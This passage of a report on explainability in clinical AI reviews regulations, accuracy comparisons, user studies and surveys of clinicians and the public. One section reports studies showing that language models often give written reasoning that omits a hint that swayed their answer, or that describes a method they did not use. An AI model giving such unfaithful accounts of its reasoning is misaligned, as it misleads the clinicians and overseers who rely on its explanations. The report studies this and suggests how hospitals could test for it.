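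The requirement was still in force at the time of the letter, little more than a year after developers had to comply. That is a short time to demonstrate clinical utility, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think the cards are useless, though it doesn't show that clinicians read them either. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, ONC says the change would apply from the day a final rule takes effect, so hospitals that rely on the attributes should check whether one has.

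### What the texts would ask of System C and System D

The table assumes that a hospital uses both systems to predict deterioration on a ward, unless it says otherwise.

| Text | What it is about | System C (500 trees, no reasons) | System D (C with a SHAP chart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Information about the system, and what its output means | Describe how the trees work and what 11% means | The same, though the chart helps with "why" |
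| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (voluntary) | Whether a given audience comprehends the reasons | Add reasons that nurses can follow | Make sure that nurses can follow the chart |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from August 2028 for medical devices) | A design that lets deployers interpret the output, and instructions | Explain the score's meaning, accuracy and limits | The same, and describe what the chart can explain |
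| AI Act, Article 86 (Annex III systems) | Information for the person affected | Nothing on a ward; in emergency triage, explain the score's role in the decision | Same as C |
| GDPR, case C-203/22 (solely automated decisions) | Information that the person can understand and use to contest the decision | Explain which data counted, and perhaps what would have changed the result | The same, because the chart does not show what would have changed the result |
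| FDA, fourth criterion | Whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice | Urgent use: regulated as a device. Other uses: disclose inputs, data and key variables | Urgent use: regulated as a device. Other uses: the chart covers some of the key variables |
| 2024 transparency principles (not binding) | Clear information about the device | Communicate its purpose, performance and limits | The same, with the chart as part of its logic |
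| US source attributes (removal proposed) | Information about the model | Complete the list of attributes | Same as C |

None of these texts would require the vendor to replace the 500 trees with a model that people can read, even though ISO and IEC have a term for that property. A readable model would make some of the explanations easier to write, but the vendor would still have to describe the training data and the score's accuracy.

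The requirements about understanding are the hardest to check from documents alone. The FDA's guidance says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether they have met the fourth criterion.

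## Do the labels describe models correctly?

People often expect more of a labeled model than the label's definition includes. Researchers have found that a black box is not always more accurate than a simple model, that users do not always understand an interpretable model, and that they do not always know an explained model's reasons.

### Are black boxes more accurate?

DARPA drew this belief as a chart for its explainable AI program. The chart ranks families of models by how well they predict and how explainable they are, with neural networks as the best predictors and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as the reverse. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning nobody plotted it from measurements, but they also write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

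Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She notes that the chart's axes have no units, and questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. She also objects that the chart seems to show several algorithms competing on one fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at their results, correct the data and try again, and a readable model makes faults in the data easier to find. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models used a small number of meaningful features.

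Simple models also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 facts about a person. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of a typing error, only about 27% of forms (0.99^130) would be free of errors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS. If nurses made typing errors at the same rate, System A, the three-feature score, would have a wrong entry for about 3% of patients. System C, with its 300 features, would have at least one for about 95%, though a single wrong value among 300 would often make little difference.

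Rudin's claim is mainly about data in tables with meaningful features, such as age or lactate. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy for images, but thinks developers can make even image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely cited medical example, a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, but a program that learned rules from the same kind of data found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that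 used the rule to choose outpatients would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but had no way to know what else the networks had learned. Pregnancy, for example, might also have appeared protective for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

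Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with additive models, which fit one curve per feature and include the Explainable Boosting Machine. They tried these models with and without terms for pairs of features. The table compares their AUCs with those of other models on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For the pneumonia data, the AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

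| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted ensemble (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat both ensembles, which belong to the same broad class as System C. The gaps are too small for the exact ranking to matter much, but the black boxes had no clear advantage. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, roughly the same margin as the additive model with pairs. On another pneumonia dataset, though, the neural networks had scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, so researchers whose only readable option was a poor model did have to choose between accuracy and readability.

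The new model also learned that asthma lowered the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed protective too, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

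Recent comparisons on medical tables mostly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an Explainable Boosting Machine, a glass-box model, with nine other models on health survey data. In one of the main tests, the glass-box model scored 0.8430, against 0.8430 and 0.8439 for two leading tree ensembles and 0.8432 for a neural network. The highest score, 0.8440, came from a foundation model, a large neural network already trained on many other tables. It took over 19 minutes to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the glass-box model took a tenth of a second. The study attributes differences in reported accuracy to target leakage, which occurs when a feature gives away the answer. For example, a survey question about heart medication would make heart disease very easy to predict.

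The newest black boxes do not always beat older ones either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared another foundation model with two tree ensembles on eight medical datasets. The foundation model did better on the diabetes and heart disease data but worse on two large intensive care datasets. It scored 0.792 and 0.759 on those two, while the better ensemble scored 0.819 and 0.792. The comparison did not include a glass-box model.

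Results outside medicine are a little less favorable to readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network beat standard interpretable models on nearly all of the datasets tested, but performed slightly worse than a leading tree ensemble on several.

There is also an abstract argument that requiring explainability must lower performance. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that the explainable models for a task are a subset of all possible models, and the best model in a subset cannot beat the best one overall. This is true, but the best explainable model may perform just as well. The argument also concerns the best models that could exist, so it is little help in predicting which ones developers will find with the data they have.

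Shrinking a glass-box model until people can read it can make it less accurate. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained additive models to predict deaths in intensive care. With 714 features, their model had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the 0.870 of the best neural network from an earlier benchmark. Doctors could not realistically check 714 curves and more than 250,000 possible pairs of features, so the researchers cut the model to 34 features and 34 pairs, and the AUC fell to 0.850. Both versions were glass boxes, so the loss came from making the model smaller.

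### Do people understand interpretable models?

The 714-feature model illustrates Lipton's point that a linear model with very many features can be hard to follow. If a vendor published a version of System A with 714 weights, it would be as open to inspection as the original, but a nurse who spent five seconds on each feature would need about an hour to work out one patient's risk.

Even with small models, seeing the weights may help people less than one would expect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to groups, some using a model with two features and others a model with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price.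 Another group had no model. The models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so the groups with a model differed mainly in how it looked on the screen.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. In Lipton's terms, they could simulate it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box, although most would have done better by copying the model.

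The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this error less than people who could not see them.

The later experiments suggest why. When people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model, those who could see the weights became better at correcting its mistakes. When the screen flagged an apartment's unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Nurses on a ward may not behave like members of the public pricing apartments, but if they do, a note on System A's screen that a recent seizure can raise lactate might help them more than the weights do.

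Technical training does not solve the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. Each participant got either an additive model with charts of its curves or a tree ensemble with charts of its SHAP values. Kaur and colleagues had planted or identified six problems for them to find. In one, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

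On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 noticed the age problem. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP charts, which is evidence for glass-box models. The researchers scrambled the labels for about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but people in all groups still tended to rate it as ready for use.

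A later experiment found that such charts can make people's understanding worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. People with additive-model or SHAP charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as a group with only the usual data analysis tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive charts did not help either, and took more mental effort. The researchers suggest that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that charts let them find one quickly.

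Doctors have an advantage over these participants because they know what the features mean. Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether this was enough for them to check a model before a hospital used it. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction, then examined eight charts from the intensive care model, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors judged yes-or-no statements about the charts, such as that risk rises when a patient takes more than 15 breaths a minute. They got 83% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

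The doctors then had to say which charts they would keep in the model, and they hardly agreed. They scored 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the agreement chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the doctors set different standards. Some kept most of the charts and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only charts that matched what they already knew.

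This is a problem for the kind of repair Caruana and colleagues recommend. Almost any doctor would object to a model in which asthma protects against pneumonia, but many curves are less obviously wrong. A hospital's doctors can find and discuss these curves if they are readable, but the hospital still needs a way to decide whose judgment to follow. The study was small and did not measure whether the doctors' choices would have made the model safer.

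### Does an explanation disclose a model's reasons?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because a complete match would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation model agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a nurse cannot tell which group a patient is in.

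Even an explanation model that always gives the same answer as the black box may calculate that answer differently. In Rudin's example, journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that used only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. Rudin concludes only that the journalists' model could not show whether COMPAS depends on race.

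An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's answer. Rudin shows two highlighted versions of a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look almost the same. The highlighting shows which parts of the image mattered, but not how the network used them. System D's chart has a milder version of this problem, because its bars do not show how the 500 trees combined lactate with the other features.

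System E, the chatbot, is harder to assess because its explanation looks like an account of its reasoning. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a language model added 36 and 59 internally. One set of internal patterns estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

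Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its written reasoning omits something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

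Other tests give very different rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues gave models no hints and asked them pairs of questions, such as whether one place is farther south than another and then whether the second is farther south than the first. If a model consistently answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, at least one answer must come from something other than the argument. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for a small OpenAI model to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. The test catches unfaithful explanations only when they lead to contradictions, so a model with a low rate may still give others.

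Also in 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR repeated the hint experiment with harder hints that took several steps to decode. The models then nearly always wrote out how they had used the hints, because they needed the written steps to reach the answer. A chatbot can probably estimate a rough risk for a patient with fast breathing and high lactate without written steps, so System E's task is more like using the simple hints, which models often failed to mention. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies and may mention hints at different rates.

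A hospital could run the same kind of test on System E by entering a patient's details several times, with and without a remark such as "the consultant isn't worried about her". If the risk estimate regularly dropped from 11% to 6% with the remark, but the paragraph still mentioned only breathing and lactate, the hospital would know that the paragraph omitted the remark's effect.

### Do users need to understand the model?

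Some researchers think these problems matter less than they seem, because doctors do not need to understand a tool that works. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still do not know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. They rely on trials instead. London argues that less accurate models put patients at risk, so a general preference for simple models, without evidence of an offsetting benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice". Maya Krishnan similarly thinks that many worries about opaque systems have other solutions.

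Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who helped build a model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms, calls the black box problem "a myth". In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, she argues that there are many methods for interpreting a model's results and that doctors already depend on technologies they do not really understand, such as MRI. The evidence on faithfulness weakens her first argument but not the second. In the same article, Lipton says people often look at several pretty pictures and choose the one that matches what they wanted to see.

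Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, is more worried that nobody knows how often the new models are wrong. Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrest, says doctors want to know how a system's decisions compare with their own, so they try some cases on it and see what it does. Ashby's engineer studied a sealed box in essentially the same way.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because doctors can usually expect a drug that worked in a trial to work in other hospitals, but a model may fail when the setting changes. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. They reply that explaining each prediction would not solve this problem. A hospital can compare its own patients and equipment with those in the training data, even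 if the model is a black box.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) defend clinicians who prefer interpretable systems. Their main argument is that a model's accuracy benefits patients only if clinicians respond well to its output, which they may ignore or misread if they do not understand the system. A somewhat less accurate model could therefore lead to better care. They also argue that even if the preference is a prejudice, developers have a reason to respect it, because an unused system does not help patients. They do not think that post hoc explanations solve the problem, so their argument favors System A over System D.

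The cardiac arrest system in Copenhagen is an example of the gap they describe, since it recognized more arrests than the dispatchers did but made no significant difference when the dispatchers used it. The apartment experiments are evidence against interpretability closing this gap, because people followed a transparent model no more closely than a black box. Those participants were not experts, however, and Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which experts were especially likely to reject algorithms. Experiments with clinicians are better evidence than either the apartment experiments or that research.

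Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and paired the arguments with counterarguments. They found no consensus and no trend over time. They quote London's reply to people who cite the asthma case as an argument for explainability. London says the pneumonia model correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and the mistake was to use it for a different question. London adds that even a simple system with fuller data about treatment would learn that asthma is dangerous for patients who do not go to intensive care. This is a fair point about the cause of the error, but the researchers in the 1990s discovered the error because they could read the rule.

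Some argue that patients cannot freely consent to a recommendation if nobody can tell them what it was based on. Others reply that informed consent has always been about a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Blackman and Veerapen agree with the second view, noting that doctors already treat illnesses whose cause nobody can identify.

They conclude that there are strong reasons not to let a black box make decisions by itself, but that these reasons do not apply when a clinician uses one as an aid. They think many arguments for explainability confuse the two situations. They also argue that a clinician who has other information can weigh a black box's treatment advice against it, while a clinician who has none could not judge an explanation anyway.

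The dilemma leaves out a common situation that Rudin describes, in which a user knows something important about a case and needs to find out whether the model has already used it. Judges who use COMPAS have to allow for the seriousness of the current crime themselves, because the score does not include it, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a patient has just had a seizure cannot tell from System C's screen whether the 11% already reflects it. A list of the model's 300 features would answer the question if seizures were not on it. If they were, someone would still have to run the prediction again without the seizure to show the nurse how much it had counted.

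## What do clinicians and the public take the words to mean?

Most clinicians and patients take the meanings of these words from everyday speech, their training and the systems they already use, and have never read the definitions that researchers and regulators argue about. Researchers have measured how a system's name changes people's opinion of it, and have asked clinicians and the public what they want from an explanation. The answers depend heavily on how the question describes the choice.

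### How a name changes people's opinion of a system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge a system differently under different names. In the first of two online studies, 397 English-speaking adults each saw one of ten terms: algorithm, artificial intelligence, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model or technical system. Without any further description, they rated the system from 1 to 5 on six properties, including complexity, meaning how hard it seemed to understand.

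People rated "artificial intelligence" at about 3.8 for complexity, and "machine learning" almost the same. Compared with "artificial intelligence", they rated "algorithm", "computer" and "technical system" about a quarter of a point lower, and "automated system" and "decision support system" half a point lower. The choice of term accounted for 11% of the variation in complexity ratings, and most of the variation came from other differences between people. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity ratings.

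"Decision support system" is the usual name for software like Systems A to D. Participants also rated it about half a point lower than "artificial intelligence" for competence, meaning what they thought it could do. A vendor that changed its name for System C, the ensemble of 500 trees, from "decision support" to "AI" might therefore make it seem both harder to understand and more capable. But the terms made no significant difference when participants compared the system with a human on 13 specific tasks, including medical diagnosis. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

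In the second study, 622 people read a short story about a worker. Either a manager or a system called by one of six names assigned him a maintenance task or evaluated his performance. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the decision-maker to do this well.

| Who or what decides | Trust when evaluating a worker | Trust when assigning work |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
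| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |

For evaluating a worker, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than "artificial intelligence", but for assigning work, they trusted it least of the six names. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" differed by about 2.5 points between the two tasks. The name also affected ratings of fairness, but a longer set of questions about procedural justice showed no effect.

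Langer and colleagues did not test the labels "black box", "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent". Their results make it plausible that these labels affect people's opinions too, but cannot show in which direction or by how much. The participants were members of the public rating a system they had never used. A nurse who had seen a year of System C's predictions would have much more information about it than its name.

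### Other meanings in a hospital

The term "black box" already has other meanings for clinicians. A "black box warning" is the everyday name for the FDA's boxed warning, the strongest warning on a prescription drug's label, so a pharmacist who hears that System C is a black box might think first of danger. Some operating rooms also have a recorder called a black box, which stores video, sound and the patient's vital signs during surgery. Like a flight recorder, it helps people find out what happened, whereas people can't see how a black box model reaches its output.

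Radiologists interpret scans, so an "interpretable" result could suggest an image clear enough to read. Designers sometimes call a tool "transparent" when people can use it without noticing it. System C would be transparent in that sense if its percentage appeared in the patient's record with no extra clicks, even though nobody could follow its 500 trees.

These confusions are possible but undocumented. A word can have two meanings without any clinician mistaking one for the other, and the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. A researcher could test for confusion by asking pharmacists and surgeons to explain in their own words what a "black box model" is.

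### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They first asked what each clinician understood by "explainability". They then described an imaginary system that warned intensive care clinicians of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, or gave emergency clinicians a high-risk score for a patient who seemed generally well.

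The clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues, whereas most researchers define it in terms of understanding a model. A clinician who has to justify calling the emergency team needs reasons that other clinicians will accept, and the exact path through 500 decision trees would not provide them.

They wanted to know which features had driven a prediction, both for the individual patient and for patients in general. They also wanted to know what the model had not taken into account, such as a part of the patient's history. Knowing this would help the nurse who wonders whether the 11% already reflects a seizure. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, as long as it was clear why.

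Some of what the clinicians asked for falls outside the usual definitions. They regarded a score for the model's certainty as a kind of explanation. They also wanted to see how a patient's condition had changed over time, and wanted the output to point to something they could do. Examples of similar past patients, a common kind of explanation in research, did not appeal to them for urgent work, though some were curious about how those patients had been treated. Their continued use of a tool would depend largely on whether it kept proving right about their own patients.

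Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, draw on these interviews for a set of design principles. They note that the clinicians, unlike engineers, did not separate a model's certainty from its explanation. They also quote an intensive care clinician who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". System A, the three-feature score, would satisfy that clinician. System D's SHAP chart would satisfy those who asked about features, but it shows neither certainty nor the patient's recent trend.

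Ten clinicians from one hospital, all familiar with machine learning tools, provide limited evidence for general claims. The two imaginary cases may also have affected the answers, because in both the model had just contradicted the clinician, which is when people are most likely to ask for reasons.

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger group for *Definition and attributes of a good explanation for health AI*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, the researchers revise it, and the experts answer again. Of the 135 people invited, 39 took part in at least one round. They were clinicians, AI developers, and theorists such as psychologists and philosophers. The study did not include patients, and none of the 17 regulators invited replied.

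In the first round, the experts rated pieces of published definitions of an explanation. Many found this difficult and objected that the definition depends on who needs the explanation and why, much as Nyrup and Robinson argue. In the second round, they rated a vaguer definition, an output that helps users achieve their purpose, and 69% gave it a 5 or 6 out of 7. Some commented that it did not distinguish an explanation from the prediction itself. By that definition, the bare "11%" on System C's screen could count as an explanation if it helped a nurse decide what to do.

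Kyrimi and colleagues used the comments to write a final definition. It describes an explanation as a tool that gives a user insights into how a model works, what it is for and why it produced a particular output. The experts did not vote on this version.

They agreed more readily on what makes an explanation good. In the second round, 97% rated it important that an explanation suit its purpose, 94% that users find it comprehensible, 91% that it convey how certain the prediction is, and 84% that it be faithful to the model. Only 72% rated it important that an explanation be "transparent", which here meant helping the user understand the system's underlying logic. With 32 people in that round, the gap between comprehensible and faithful is about three people, which is too small to show that experts care less about faithfulness. The paragraph from System E, the chatbot, might do well on comprehensibility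 and badly on faithfulness.

The experts also compared pairs of explanations for two medical cases. Most preferred the more informative one in each pair, but some asked for things that were not on the questionnaire, including possible actions and details of the training data. People may find it easier to say what is missing from a specific explanation than to define a good one.

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who worked in HIV care in South Carolina tried a mock-up of a system that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. They included doctors, pharmacists, nurses and social workers, and took part between March and September 2025. The mock-up showed three invented patients at low, medium and high risk. Beside the risk, it displayed a chart from LIME, a method that, like SHAP, shows which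 features influenced a prediction.

Wu and colleagues report that the clinicians wanted more explanation when the system's estimate differed from their own judgment. The quoted evidence for this comes from one participant, who would probably not open the explanation if the estimated risk matched their impression of the patient, but would want to know why if it didn't. Others wanted explanations for different purposes. One said that understanding how the system calculated the number would make it easier to trust, and also wanted to know how the system defined failure.

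Two others wanted to know which problem to tackle first. One said if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would work on that first. The other imagined a 67% risk of which 15% came from homelessness, which would be a reason to ask a social worker about housing.

Both read a feature's share as the amount of risk that fixing the problem would remove, which is a misreading of LIME as much as of SHAP. Finding someone a home may well help them keep taking their medicine, but the chart cannot show how much. A vendor could explain this in the manual, but the clinicians would still lack the help they wanted, which was with deciding what to do about the risk. One said, "I don't need a risk assessment", and they could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load.

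Some of the participants' difficulties were unrelated to the model. The mock-up numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant could not tell how old a record of drug use was. Both problems made the output harder to interpret, but a buyer would not learn about either from a label such as "explainable".

### What the public chooses

Several studies have asked the public whether they would give up accuracy for an explanation. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues studied two citizens' juries in England, each of 18 people who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). Ploug, Sundby and colleagues surveyed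 1,027 Danish adults (*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2021). Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023 (*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 2025).

The results seem to contradict each other because the studies differed in what they counted as an explanation and in what people had to give up to get one.

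| Study | What counted as an explanation | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussberger and colleagues | An account in non-technical terms, so that people can understand how the AI reached its decision | A slider from "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the reverse | People leaned towards accuracy |
| Van der Veer and colleagues | Full: anyone can trace the reasoning from start to end. Partial: people know which variables matter, but not how | Worse than an expert with a full explanation, as good as an expert with a partial one, or better than an expert with none | In two medical cases, 86% and 92% chose the most accurate system |
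| Ploug and colleagues | As much explanation as for a physician's decision, less, or none | Systems that differed in six ways, all at least as good as a physician | Explanation carried 27.3% of the weight, performance 6.6% |
| Busch and colleagues | A "clearly comprehensible" decision path | High accuracy with a comprehensible path, or higher accuracy without one | 70.2% chose the comprehensible path |

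In surveys like the Danish one, an attribute's weight depends on how much people's choices change between its worst and best levels. Explanation ranged from none to as much as a physician's decision would have, while performance ranged only from as good as a physician to significantly better, so the result does not mean that people care four times as much about explanations as about accuracy. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse than a physician. Whether a physician kept responsibility for the decision had the most weight, at 46.8%.

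The hospital patients' choice was also made easier because the comprehensible system still had "a high degree of accuracy". The slider, by contrast, went as far as a system that was "not at all accurate". Few people would want such a system in medicine, however well someone could explain it, so some preference for accuracy was almost certain. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

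These differences do not fully explain the juries' votes. Jurors could have chosen a system that was as good as a human expert and gave a partial explanation, but only five of the 36 chose it for diagnosing strokes and two for matching donated kidneys to patients. Jurors mostly cited the benefits of accurate decisions, such as saving lives after a stroke and wasting fewer donated kidneys, and treated the explanation as secondary. One comment in the group discussions of the kidney case was, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For a system that screened job applicants, where a rejected candidate could learn from the reasons, 20 of the 36 chose the partial explanation. For one that helped decide what happened to people accused of crimes, the full explanation got the most votes, 15.

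The juries considered explanations for the person affected by a decision, and might have voted differently on whether a stroke doctor should see the reasons. The witnesses may also have influenced them, since the medical cases had witnesses who included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other cases were people who would use the systems. The juries also had to assume that better explanations make a system less accurate, which is often untrue of models that use tables of patient data.

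Research by Nussberger and colleagues suggests that the public may not distinguish much between these words. The researchers wrote about "interpretability" but told participants about "explainable" AI, because they thought that word more intuitive. In two of the studies they used "understandable" instead. With each wording, participants considered the quality more than moderately important, and more so when the stakes were high. However, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to different words. They also gave some description of what each word meant, so the results cannot show how people would interpret the word on a product label without a description.

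System E's paragraph gives an account in non-technical terms, so a patient could reasonably say that the system meets the definition in Nussberger and colleagues' first study, whether or not the account is faithful. System D gives roughly what the juries called a partial explanation, because its chart shows that lactate mattered but not how the trees used it.

### How well people understand doctors

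The Danish survey used a physician's decision as its standard for a good explanation. That standard may be lower than it sounds. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 people on why patients are reluctant to use medical AI. They were reluctant partly because algorithms seemed like a black box, and partly because they overestimated how well they understood how human doctors make decisions. For example, a patient might feel sure they know how a doctor judges a mole until someone asks them for the steps.

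If so, AI seems opaque to people partly because they compare it with doctors, whom they only think they understand. Doctors may still be less opaque in practice, because a patient can ask a doctor further questions and hold the doctor responsible for the answer.

Cadario and colleagues also found that brief interventions aimed at people's subjective understanding of medical AI made them more willing to use it, according to a summary from the journal that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy reposted as *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021). But people can feel that they understand a system without being able to say when it will be wrong. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues tested, for example, were confident about charts in which they had missed most of the planted problems. To find out whether patients understood System E's paragraph, a hospital would therefore have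 to ask them something they could get wrong, such as whether the chatbot had used a particular test result.

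## Can clinicians act on the explanations they are given?

Clinicians may say that an explanation is clear, change a decision after seeing it, or make a better decision because of it. Researchers often measure only one of these outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A nurse might understand the chart on System D, the ensemble of 500 trees with SHAP values, and do nothing differently. The nurse might also act on the chart and call a doctor to a patient who doesn't need one.

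### Do clinicians understand the explanations?

When clinicians try SHAP charts, they usually like them. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the screen of a sepsis test with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. They said every time that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values. The main outcomes did not include whether the clinicians would have treated a patient differently.

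*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study with cardiovascular staff, found similar enthusiasm. One clinician was pleased that the chart ranked a blood test highest, because this "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Most found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation. A clinician's first guess and the model's prediction can both be wrong, even when the chart reassures the clinician by confirming the guess.

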